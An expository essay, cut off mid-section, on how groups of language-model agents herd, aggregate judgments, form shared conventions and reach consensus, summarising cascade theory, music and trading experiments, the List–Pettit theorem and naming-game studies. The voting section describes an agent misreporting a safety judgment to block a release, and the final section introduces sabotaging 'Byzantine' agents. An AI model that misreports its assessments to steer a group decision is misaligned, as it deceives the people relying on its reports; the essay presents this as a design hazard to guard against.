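Suppose agents decide in turn whether to install a software update that is equally likely to be safe or faulty. Each agent runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, independently of the other tests. Each agent also sees earlier agents' decisions, but not their test results. If an agent's evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

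1. The first agent has only its own test, so its decision reveals the result.
2. The second agent also follows its own test. If that test contradicts the first agent's decision, the evidence is balanced and the agent's own test settles it. Its decision therefore reveals its result too.
3. If both installed the update, the third agent knows of two favourable tests. Even if its own test is unfavourable, the update is still 70% likely to be safe, so it installs whatever its test shows.
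4. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third agent's decision. It faces the same choice on the same evidence and installs as well, and so does every agent after it.

This run of copying is a cascade. If the first two agents disagree, their tests cancel out and the third agent starts afresh.

Two tests are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. If they disagree, the process starts over. The chance that the cascade is wrong is therefore 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. Cascades usually start early, and the chance that none has begun after ten agents is about 1%.

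The 16% chance of error is the same whether ten agents follow or ten million, because the followers' tests never affect a decision. If 101 agents decided by majority vote, each voting by its own test, they would be wrong less than once in 50,000 times. A cascade of any length is about as accurate as a majority vote of five independent agents. Each agent is still right to join the cascade, because relying on its own test alone would give it a 30% chance of error.

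The chance of a wrong cascade depends on what agents do when the evidence is balanced. If they toss a coin, the chance rises to about 25%, because the second agent's decision no longer reliably reveals its test result. An agent that slightly overrates its own evidence will follow its own result instead of tossing a coin, which can help the agents after it.

Cascades are also fragile. A thousand agents may have installed the update, but the evidence behind their choices is only two more favourable tests than unfavourable ones. If somebody publishes one new unfavourable test, that lead falls to one, and the next agent whose own test is unfavourable will refuse the update.

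*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents herd after a finite number of turns under a protocol that combines their output with this kind of probability calculation. The proof does not cover agents acting without the protocol, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they herd.

### Recommending unfamiliar songs

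The strongest evidence of herding comes from a repetition of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song, and early leads tended to grow. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 168,480 agents on 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026).

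They used 48 newly generated songs, so that no model could have met them in training. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. It saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds":

- One independent world had 1,440 agents, who saw the titles in random order and no information about other agents' choices.
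- Eight weak-influence worlds had 720 agents each, who saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the titles still in random order.
- Eight strong-influence worlds, also of 720 agents, showed the same counts and listed the most recommended songs first.

The independent world gives the solo baseline. To measure drift from it, the researchers compared each song's share of all recommendations in an influence world, *p*, with its share in the independent world, *q*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

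D = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), added up over all the songs

Identical shares give 0. With only two songs that were equally popular in the independent world, D would be about 0.19 if one took 80% of the recommendations and 0.49 if it took 95%. (The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count, so that a song with none in the independent world would not make D infinite.)

On average, models diverged about nine times as far as people did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Models that do not reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

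Unpredictability measures whether the worlds drifted to different favourites, because divergence could be high even if every world drifted to the same new ones. It is the difference between a song's shares in two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. Under strong influence it averaged 2.4 percentage points, more than the 2.1% share an average song receives. Two random halves of the independent world differed by only 0.3 points. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people, but three reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

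The first few agents often determined the result. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, songs' shares among the first 30 agents correlated at 0.998 with their shares among the other 690. Final shares correlated at only 0.12 with those in the independent world.

A bad start might matter little if later agents corrected it. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the independent ranking. In the original Music Lab, the later ranking was closer to the independent one in 15 of 16 worlds. Under weak influence, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Reasoning models herded less but did not reliably correct themselves. The rankings might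 still have improved with more agents.

The comparison with people is rough because people listened to the music and chose how many songs to try, whereas agents read lyrics and had to pick four. People also strongly preferred songs near the top of a list, even a randomly ordered one, while most models did not, so some of the human herding under strong influence may have been a response to position rather than popularity. If so, the comparison understates how much more the models responded to popularity. These differences don't affect the comparison between worlds running on the same model, which is enough to show that the counts caused the agents to herd. That comparison does not show that the agents chose worse songs, because the songs have no correct ranking.

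### Trading on private information

Agents herded less than people in a study from the US Federal Reserve. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated with AI agents an experiment previously run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and the current price, and says whether it would buy, sell or do nothing after a good signal and after a bad one. A computer then picks one trader to trade and updates the price.

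Whether herding is profitable depends on how the price moves. If the price fully reflects the earlier trades, a trader always does best to follow its own signal. If the price moves too slowly, earlier trades contain information that the price doesn't reflect, and copying them can be profitable. If the price never moves, the experiment is essentially the cascade model with money.

The table averages the results of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The human herding figures come from the updated version, Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026).

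| Price | Bought on good signal and sold on bad: agents | People | Herded: agents | People | Herding was the best choice for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects all trades | 61% | 46% | 0% | 5% | never |
| Moves slowly | 97% | 51% | 0% | 6% | 37% of decisions |
| Never moves | over 99% | – | 0% | – | 38% of decisions |

The people did not herd much either. When they departed from their own signals, they mostly did so in other ways, such as refusing to trade or betting against the trend. It is more surprising that the agents copied in 0% of the situations where they should have under the cascade model.

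Their written reasoning shows why. In one case that Hansen and Lee describe, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing. Claude 3.7 received a bad signal, which on its own implied a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell at 62. With the earlier trades taken into account as well, the expected value was about 83, so it should have bought.

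This mistake costs the individual agent money but preserves information for the group. If every agent follows its own signal, counting the trades is close to counting independent votes. Designers who correct the mistake may lose that benefit. When Hansen and Lee included instructions on when herding was the best choice, agents herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price market, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

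### Why the results differ

The trading agents had a precise private signal and a simple way of turning it into a price. The song agents had to choose from 48 titles before reading any lyrics, so the recommendation counts were probably the best guide to quality they had at that stage, and following them may have been sensible.

The strength of private evidence seems to affect how much models follow others. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models one private clue and the decisions of up to three advisers, all equally reliable, and estimated how much weight the models put on each. Probability theory prescribes a weight of 1 for each. When the evidence was right 70% of the time, as in the trading experiment, models gave their own clue a weight of 0.85 and each adviser about 0.71. When it was right only 55% of the time, they gave their own clue 0.81 and each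 adviser about 1.55. The 70% cases were about investments and the 55% cases about criminal trials, so the subject may explain some of the difference.

The value of the currency seems to affect agents' trading less than one would expect. Hansen and Lee made their currency worthless in one test and worth a million pounds a unit in another, and the agents traded much as before. The payoff rule probably mattered because it gave the agents something to calculate.

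How a system displays earlier choices can also produce herding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which an agent read how many peers had chosen each answer. When the researchers replaced the counts with a round-table discussion, herding fell considerably and in some set-ups disappeared. They suspect the models had recognised the original experiment as a conformity test. But a discussion also gives agents arguments, which could make them rely less on how many peers chose each answer.

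Sometimes an option is worth more to an agent when others choose it too, which economists call a network effect. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of six scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. The scholars value the trip itself at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points, it costs each of them 4.4, and each gains half a point for every other scholar who comes. Four will attend. The scholar who values the trip at 3 gains 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1, while the one who values it at 2 would lose 0.4 by joining them. If all six scholars work this out, each will expect four to attend.

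Fifty GPT-5 agents in a larger version of the game did not reach the expected answer. Without a record of earlier rounds, their forecasts of attendance were typically off by 6.7 participants when the network effect was weak and 14.0 when it was strong. Knowing the results of earlier rounds helped them coordinate, provided that prices had moved steadily in one direction and so gave them a pattern to follow. With rising prices and the longest record, the errors fell to 2.2 and 5.2. When prices swung up and down before settling, the error with a strong network effect was still 13.9.

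In *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) ran the six-player game with Alibaba's Qwen models and reported a persistent "AI optimism". At a price of 5.99 and with a strong network effect, agents expected about four participants where the theory predicted one. This may be less irrational than it sounds, because a shared forecast of four would come true. The paper's payoff formula gives each agent 0.75 points for every participant, apparently including itself. If everyone expected four participants, the agent with a value of 3 would gain 3 + (4 × 0.75) − 5.99 = 0.01 and take part, as would the three agents with higher values.

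### Do more capable models herd less?

In the song experiment, more capable models tended to diverge less. Hashemi and colleagues compared divergence with each model's score on a general index of ability and found a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where −1 would mean that a more capable model always diverged less. In the opinion studies, however, larger and more capable models tended to follow the majority more closely.

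Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this conflict. More capable models may be better at using whatever information is relevant. When an agent chooses between "k" and "z", the majority's choice is the only useful information, so this ability would increase conformity. An agent choosing songs can also consider the lyrics and a listener's tastes, so the same ability would reduce conformity.

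Two results fit this pattern less well. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the trading models, ignored the earlier trades even when they were relevant, while Llama 3 mentioned them more often. Some models may also be more easily influenced than others. Gemma 3 27B diverged more than any other model in the song experiment's weak-influence worlds, and was among the most prone to getting trapped in De Marzo and colleagues' opinion study. Running the same models on both tasks, with and without useful private evidence, would be a fairer test. The index also can't separate ability from reasoning, since the reasoning models averaged 32 on it and the others averaged 11.

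### Limiting the influence of early choices

Hiding the counts removes the feedback. In the song experiment, this made the results almost the same in both halves of the population. But it also deprives agents of any useful information in earlier choices. The experiment could not measure this loss because no song was objectively best.

Random order is a weaker remedy. Divergence was lower with random order than with popularity order in 12 of the 13 models, but every model still departed from its independent choices while the counts were visible. Letting agents examine 12 songs instead of four also helped, reducing average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75.

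If agents must act in turn, the best-informed agent should not go first. Suppose the first agent's test in the update example were right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Every later agent would follow the first, even when its own test disagreed, so the group would be right 71% of the time instead of 84%. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a cascade can still start among the junior members.

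A more thorough remedy is to have each agent record its judgement before it sees anyone else's. None of these sequential experiments tested this, although Kaesberg and colleagues found a small gain in accuracy when agents drafted answers before a discussion. The theory strongly supports it, because if later agents can read every earlier test result as well as every decision, evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually becomes almost certain of the right answer. If each agent sees the test result of only its immediate predecessor, a wrong cascade can still last forever.

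The record also has to be detailed enough to show what each agent found. Suppose agents rate the update's safety as 0, ½ or 1, and lose points according to the square of their distance from the truth. An agent that is 70% confident in its test result expects to lose 0.3 by giving the rating that matches it, 0 or 1, and 0.25 by answering ½. It answers ½ whether its test was favourable or not, so the next agent learns nothing. With five evenly spaced ratings, it would answer ¾ after a favourable test and ¼ after an unfavourable one, and the next agent could tell which result it got.

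## Group preferences and verdicts that no member holds

A group of agents can reach a position that none of its members holds, even if no agent copies another or makes a mistake. People then tend to say that the group "thinks" or "wants" something, which conflates three claims. A group verdict may be one that no member would give, such as approving a product that every agent voted to reject. A group preference may be one that no member has, as when a population nearly always settles on the same one of two words, although each agent alone picks both equally often. A group goal would be one that the group works towards but no member pursues. The arithmetic of combining votes is enough to produce such verdicts, and there is good experimental evidence for such preferences. Such goals would matter most for safety, but there is almost no evidence for them.

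### Votes on linked questions

Suppose three agents decide whether to release a piece of software. Their instructions are to release it if it is both safe and useful, and otherwise to hold it back.

| | Safe? | Useful? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every agent has followed the instructions, but if the group takes a majority vote on each question, its combined verdicts violate them. The group concludes that the software is safe and useful but should stay unreleased, a combination of views that no member holds. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first studied in courts where several judges vote on the same case.

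The three votes can happen at different times. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. A group of agents that keeps a log of its decisions is in the same position, and a contradiction may go unnoticed if the votes are weeks apart.

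With two conditions, at least one agent must favour release whenever majorities accept both, because two majorities of the same group always overlap. With three conditions, there may be no such agent. Suppose the software must also be legal, and each agent thinks it fails only one condition. One thinks it unsafe, one useless and one illegal. Each condition still passes by two votes to one, so if the group votes on the conditions and derives its decision from them, it releases software that all three agents would have held back. In List and Pettit's version, three employees each reject a pay sacrifice for a different reason.

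### The List–Pettit theorem

A better voting rule cannot remove the problem. List and Pettit considered rules that turn the yes-or-no judgments of two or more agents into judgments for the group, on questions that include two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and its denial. They proved that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments the agents could rationally hold.
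- Collective rationality: the group answers every question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which agent cast which ballot.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on the agents' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The software example is nearly a proof. Two agents accept "safe", two accept "useful", and two accept "not both safe and useful". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the group must either accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because the group would then hold that the software is not safe, not useful, and both safe and useful.

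The argument also holds for larger odd groups built by adding pairs of agents, where one agent in each pair answers yes to both claims and the other answers no to both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements. In an even group, a tie on "safe" is enough, because "safe" and "not safe" then have equal support and must get the same answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a stronger result that Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2007. They dropped the requirements of anonymity and of treating every question the same way, but required the group to adopt any judgment that all members share. Only a dictatorship meets their conditions, and Arrow's theorem about rankings follows as a special case.

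Designers therefore have to give something up, and one candidate is universal domain. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that majority voting stays consistent if the agents can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, all those answering yes are on one side of all those answering no. In an odd group, the middle agent then always agrees with the majority. The three software agents can't be arranged this way because each doubts something different.

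Designers can also avoid the conflict by changing the instructions. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proved that majority voting on each question is guaranteed to respect the rule linking the questions exactly when that rule can be split into requirements that each involve at most two of them. "Release only if safe" and "release only if useful" involve two questions each, but "if safe and useful, then release" involves three, which allows the majority votes to conflict. If the designers drop that requirement, so that safe and useful software may be released but need not be, the group's three majority votes no longer conflict. Grandi's result also covers majority cycles, since "if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C" links three questions too.

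### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

Designers who want to keep the full rule usually choose between two procedures. In premise-based voting, the agents vote separately on "safe" and "useful", and the decision follows from the results. In conclusion-based voting, each agent works out its own decision, and the group counts only those decisions. In the first example, the group releases the software under premise-based voting but holds it back under conclusion-based voting.

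Which one is more accurate depends on the software. Suppose each of the three agents judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, and all errors are independent.

| The software is really | Premise-based vote correct | Conclusion-based vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and useful | 61% | 49% |
| Safe or useful, but not both | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the conclusion is more cautious than voting on the premises. An agent votes for release only if it approves both conditions, which happens 49% of the time even when the software meets both. In a larger group of 101 agents, the premise-based vote is almost certain to release good software, while the conclusion-based vote releases it only about 42% of the time. The premise-based vote's advantage shrinks when agents share errors, as copies of one model do.

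Premise-based voting also gives the group a coherent explanation for its decision. In a conclusion-based vote, the agents may decide to hold the software back even though a majority considers it safe and a majority considers it useful, which leaves no reason for the decision that most agents accept.

But premise-based voting gives agents a reason to vote strategically. Agent 2 thinks the software is safe but useless. If it cares most about preventing the release, it can vote "unsafe", and the group will hold the software back. If the group voted directly on the release, Agent 2 would have no reason to misreport its view, because its honest vote is already no. A designer who wants reliable reports on safety should therefore be wary of tying them to a decision the agents care about.

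The arithmetic does not show how often real groups of agents run into the dilemma. It requires agents that disagree for different reasons, so copies of one model with the same instructions will probably meet it less often than a panel of specialists that each look for a different kind of fault.

### The naming game

In the release decision, somebody chose the questions and counted the votes. A group preference can also form without anyone doing either, as it does in the naming game. Agents are paired at random, and each chooses a word. If the words match, each agent gains 100 points, and if they differ, each loses 50. Each agent then sees its partner's word, which is all it learns about the others, and it remembers only its last five encounters.

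Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with 24 agents and ten letters of the alphabet as the words. Populations on all four models they tested came to use a single letter, and those on three of the models did so within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agreed about as quickly.

Any population that reaches agreement has to agree on something, so a group preference shows only over many runs, if one option wins more often than chance would allow. When the agents could use the whole alphabet, populations always settled on "A", but single agents already favoured it heavily. With the ten-letter list, which left out "A", agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no detectable preference in their first choice, yet some letters became the convention far more often than others.

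To find where such a bias comes from, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M and tested how Llama 3.1 70B chose after every likely history. With an empty memory, it chose M 50.8% of the time, which was not statistically different from an even split. The average was still close to even after one encounter, but rose to 56% for M after two.

The agents nearly always repeated a word that had just worked and usually switched after a failure, but they switched away from M less often than from Q. Agents that had matched on M and then met a partner using Q switched to Q 84% of the time, while agents that had matched on Q and then met a partner using M switched to M 94% of the time. Each further encounter added to this small advantage for M.

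This qualifies the idea that a group can have a preference no member has. No agent preferred M when asked at the start, but every agent had a tendency towards M that appeared only after certain experiences. Asking a fresh copy for its choice will miss that tendency, but giving it invented histories first can reveal it.

### Bias amplified, created and reversed

Flint and colleagues' August 2026 study used this approach on a larger scale. With two words and room for five encounters, an agent's memory can be in 1,365 states. The researchers tabulated how likely each model was to choose each word in every state, then used the tables to simulate populations instead of calling the model for every choice. Runs with the models themselves gave closely matching results.

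They tested eleven pairs of words, most of them about social groups, on four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For each combination they ran a population of 24 agents 1,000 times and compared its results with the choices of an agent whose memory was empty. They found three patterns, and each occurred with both Llama and GPT-4o:

- Amplified: agents choosing between "American" and "Mexican" leaned towards "Mexican", and populations settled on it more often than the agents' own leaning would suggest.
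- Created: agents choosing between "White" and "African" were neutral, meaning within about one percentage point of an even split, but populations favoured "African".
- Reversed: agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight", but populations favoured "gay".

The older mathematical version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, only amplifies that bias. The direction of the group's preference also depended on the language model. When choosing between "her" and "his", the four models' agents had nearly the same leanings, but populations of Phi-4 and QwQ agents settled on "her" and those of the other two models settled on "his".

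Population size also changed the results. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and essentially all with 1,000. Every combination of model and word pair that reached agreement became this predictable in large enough populations, but the size required ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only with six or more agents. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, writes that populations of the same model doing the same task can reach opposite outcomes just because one is bigger.

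Some large Llama populations never agreed at all. With "old" and "young", and with "less" and "more", both words stayed in use.

### The mean-field equation

Flint and colleagues explain the effect of size with an equation for a very large population. It is called a mean-field equation because it replaces the particular partners an agent meets with the average of the whole population:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

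Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*. The product *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ is the chance that an agent in state *i* meets one in state *j*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that the meeting puts the first agent into state *k*. The double sum adds up all the ways of arriving in state *k*. The term −*x*ₖ removes the agents that were already in state *k*, since each encounter gives an agent a new memory. If the double sum equals *x*ₖ for every state, the shares have stopped changing.

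A simplified case shows how the equation produces a group preference. Let agents remember only their last encounter and repeat any word that matched. After saying B and hearing A, an agent chooses A 95% of the time. After saying A and hearing B, it stays with A 15% of the time. If *y* is the share of agents choosing A in one round, then *y*² of them have matched on A, and *y*(1 − *y*) are in each of the two mismatched states. The share choosing A in the next round is

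*y*² + *y*(1 − *y*)(0.95 + 0.15) = *y* + 0.1*y*(1 − *y*)

From an even start, A's share rises to 52.5% after one round, about 90% after 22 rounds and 99% after 45. If the agents had treated the words alike, the two percentages would have added up to 100% and A's share would not have changed.

The same formula explains reversal. Suppose 55% of agents with empty memories choose B. Then *y* starts at 0.45 but still rises, because 0.1*y*(1 − *y*) is positive for any mixture. A very large population ends up on A, although its members started out preferring B.

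In a small population, chance can outweigh this push. The push shifts the share choosing A by about 2.5 percentage points in the first round, while chance typically shifts it by 16 points a round with ten agents and only half a point with 10,000. In a group of ten, whichever word gets ahead early therefore often wins, and that is more likely to be the word the agents favoured at the start.

The tables for real models are more complicated. For most combinations, Flint and colleagues found either that agreement on the usual winner was the only stable outcome, or that agreement on either word was stable. In the second case, a large population that starts with empty memories settles on the usual winner, but one that has already settled on the other word can stay with it, much like the collective memory in the opinion experiments.

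These results cover only single words with no context and populations made up of one model. When agents also gave short reasons for their choices, neutral agents still produced biased populations and the bias still grew with population size, but the researchers have not yet mapped reversal in that setting. The general finding that interaction can create a preference is well supported, but how often it does so on practical choices is unknown.

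### Shared vocabulary in groups of people and agents

Conventions may also form in groups that include people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 24 players described the same abstract figure, made of geometric pieces, for 40 rounds. Players worked in random pairs each round. Each player wrote one sentence, then saw the partner's sentence and a similarity score for the two. Players knew that some partners might be AI but not how many. The AI agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

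| Agents among the 24 players | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

The researchers think that a few agents adapt to the people and help them agree, that similar numbers of agents and people pull the group in two directions, and that a large majority of agents leads the people to adopt the agents' way of speaking. The descriptions fit this explanation. With three agents, the group's vocabulary included words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, it was mostly "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much the descriptions drew on real-world things, the group with three agents scored 0.80 and the group with 18 scored 0.05.

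People in the session with 18 agents also reported agreeing less with the final description, even though they had come to use it. The convention still matched a preference that some members of the group held, because the agents had favoured geometric descriptions from the start.

The study ran one session for each share of agents, with 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 human participants. Naming-game populations with identical settings often reach different outcomes, so one session cannot separate the effect of the agents from luck. The study's small p-values do not solve this, because players in the same session influence one another and are not independent evidence. The contrast between rabbits and triangles is large enough to take seriously, but the claim that agreement falls and then recovers as agents are added needs more sessions to support it.

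### Can a group be an agent?

The philosophical case that groups can have goals, and not just a preference for one word over another, starts from the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit observe that a group with a purpose has to keep each new decision consistent with its earlier ones. A group that follows the majority on every question may contradict itself, so to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule the majority on a question, and occasionally every member.

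The two philosophers developed this into a theory in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as any system that represents its surroundings, has aims, and acts on its representations to further those aims. One of their examples is a small robot that scans a table and stands up any cylinder that has fallen over. By this definition, a company with a charter, a record of past decisions and a procedure for keeping them consistent can also be an agent in its own right. Knowing its members' views on a question is not enough to work out the company's view, so anyone who wants to predict or criticise it has to consult the company's own record.

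Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, explains that a group that reaches contradictory results by majority vote does not qualify as an agent, because an agent cannot hold contradictory commitments at the same time. Porello also sets out List's distinction between three kinds of attitude. An aggregate attitude is just the result of a vote, a common attitude is one that every member shares, and a corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent. The vote to release the software produces an aggregate attitude, and calling it the group's own intention requires further argument.

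Individualists, such as the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, deny that the further argument succeeds. In their view, everything a group does consists of what its members do and intend, including their acceptance of its procedures. *Group Agency* accepts that the members' attitudes, together with the way the group is organised, fix the group's attitudes. It denies only that the group's attitudes match the members' question by question. Individualists can answer that a complicated function of the members' votes is still a function of their votes. The remaining disagreement is over whether a system is an agent if treating it as one is the most useful way to predict what it does.

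Porello raises a different difficulty, which is that the majority results are contradictory only if the group may combine "safe" and "useful" into "safe and useful". In the example, different pairs of agents support the two claims, and only one agent supports both. Porello develops logics that keep track of this and block the combination, which makes many majority results consistent. A group could then follow the majority without being irrational, so the argument that it must form a view of its own is much weaker. But the group would often be unable to draw conclusions from claims it has accepted.

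A more practical objection for groups of AI agents is about where their goals come from. When premise-based voting leads a group to release software that every agent rejects, the release follows from a rule the designers wrote and a procedure they chose. The group is still pursuing the designers' goal, even though no agent holds the verdict. A group can therefore be an agent in List and Pettit's sense even if all its goals came from people.

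### A test for a goal of the group's own

Outcomes alone cannot establish a goal. A ball always rolls to the bottom of a bowl, but it doesn't try to get there. The robot differs because it does different things depending on how the cylinder has fallen. A reasonable test is therefore whether a group changes its means to restore an end after somebody disturbs it:

1. State the supposed end before the run.
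2. Check that no agent has it, either in its instructions or in its answers when asked.
3. Push the group away from the end and block the route by which it usually gets there.
4. See whether it gets back by another route, and repeat with different obstacles.

Passing would be evidence of a goal, but not proof. A thermostat linked to both a heater and a fan might pass, because the definition in *Group Agency* is broad.

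Two goals could be attributed to the group in the naming game. One is to agree on some word, but wider agreement is a by-product of each agent following its instructions to score points by matching another agent's word. The other is to agree on the particular word that the population usually settles on, which no agent aims to do.

Ashery and colleagues took populations that had settled on one word and added agents that always used the other. The ordinary agents kept their convention when the added agents were below a threshold, which ranged from 2% to 67% of the population depending on the model and the word. The researchers also started Llama 3.1 populations in full agreement on the word that usually lost, and these populations switched to the usual winner on their own.

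The most goal-like behaviour in these experiments is a population's return to the usual winning word after every agent has agreed on its rival. But this happens the same way every time, with each agent choosing a word based on its recent encounters. Flint and colleagues reproduced this kind of movement using a fixed table of probabilities that doesn't represent the population or where it should end up. The return therefore doesn't require a goal, just as a ball doesn't need one to roll to the bottom of a bowl. The two-word game also gives agents no other route to the same result, so a population could not show that it had a goal even if it did. A fairer test would ban the favoured word partway through and see whether the agents found a substitute, such as a misspelling.

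### Evidence from a guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not see one another's guesses or know how many agents there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

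Identical agents do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. If all ten guess 10 and the target is 95, the total of 100 is too high. If each then lowers its guess by one, the total is 90, which is too low, and if each raises it again, the total returns to 100. The group needs some agents to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that a combination carries and its parts do not. In the earlier example of a machine that needs repair when exactly one of two warning lights is on, either light alone may reveal nothing, while the two together settle the matter. One of Riedl's measures is

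*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V* is the group's total error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive *S* means that the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the agents' separate guesses do, even when the information from each guess is added together.

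There were 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 whose agents each had an invented personality, and 200 whose agents had personalities and were also told to think about what others might do. Only about 3.5% of the groups gave a significant result individually, below the 5% a standard test would produce by chance, but the groups taken together gave a very strong result. This suggests a small effect across many groups, which would not let a designer tell whether a particular group was coordinating.

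The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. The agents' guesses, taken three at a time, reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups given this instruction, and the agents in those groups also settled into more distinct roles. Yet the three sets of groups succeeded about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy, the information that agents have in common, predicted success by itself, but groups did better when both were high. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reasonably presents this as an example of how to test claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts.

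This is weak evidence of a group goal, however, because the instructions told every agent that the guesses had to reach the target. Riedl studied only one task, and warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since it also arises in very simple systems. Freezing three agents' guesses partway through would test whether the other seven compensate. If they did, the group would have changed its means but would still be pursuing a goal its members had been given.

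A convincing case of a group goal might involve purchasing agents that are each instructed only to fill their own orders, but whose combined spending keeps returning to the same level. When their owner closes one supplier's account, they spend more with another, and when the owner caps individual orders, they place more of them. If no agent had a spending target and filling the orders didn't require that much spending, this would be good evidence of a goal belonging to the group. Neither the naming-game studies nor Riedl's experiment found anything like it. Teams of agents can do harm that no member intended, but it is much simpler to explain this as a result nobody checked for than as a goal of the team's own.

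## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty or hostile

A group can act on a decision only once its members have settled on the same one. If ten agents run an online shop and six switch to a new price while four keep the old one, customers will see both, which may be worse than either. Computer scientists call the task of getting separate machines to settle on one value the consensus problem. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give its three standard requirements:

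- Termination: every honest agent eventually decides on a value.
- Agreement: no two honest agents decide on different values.
- Validity: the value they decide on is one that an honest agent proposed.

Dropping any one of these requirements makes the problem trivial. Agents could avoid disagreement by never deciding, finish at once by each keeping their own proposal, or agree by always answering 7, regardless of what anyone proposed.

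"Honest" means only that an agent follows the procedure, so an honest agent can still be wrong about prices. Agreement is difficult because other agents may crash and go silent, or may be Byzantine. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including telling one agent "yes" and another "no". The term covers both malfunction and sabotage, because the agents that receive the messages can't tell the two apart.

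### Why ten agents can tolerate three

The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, who imagined generals camped around a city. They must all attack or all retreat, but some of them are traitors. A group of *N* agents can guarantee consensus despite *B* Byzantine members only if

*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1

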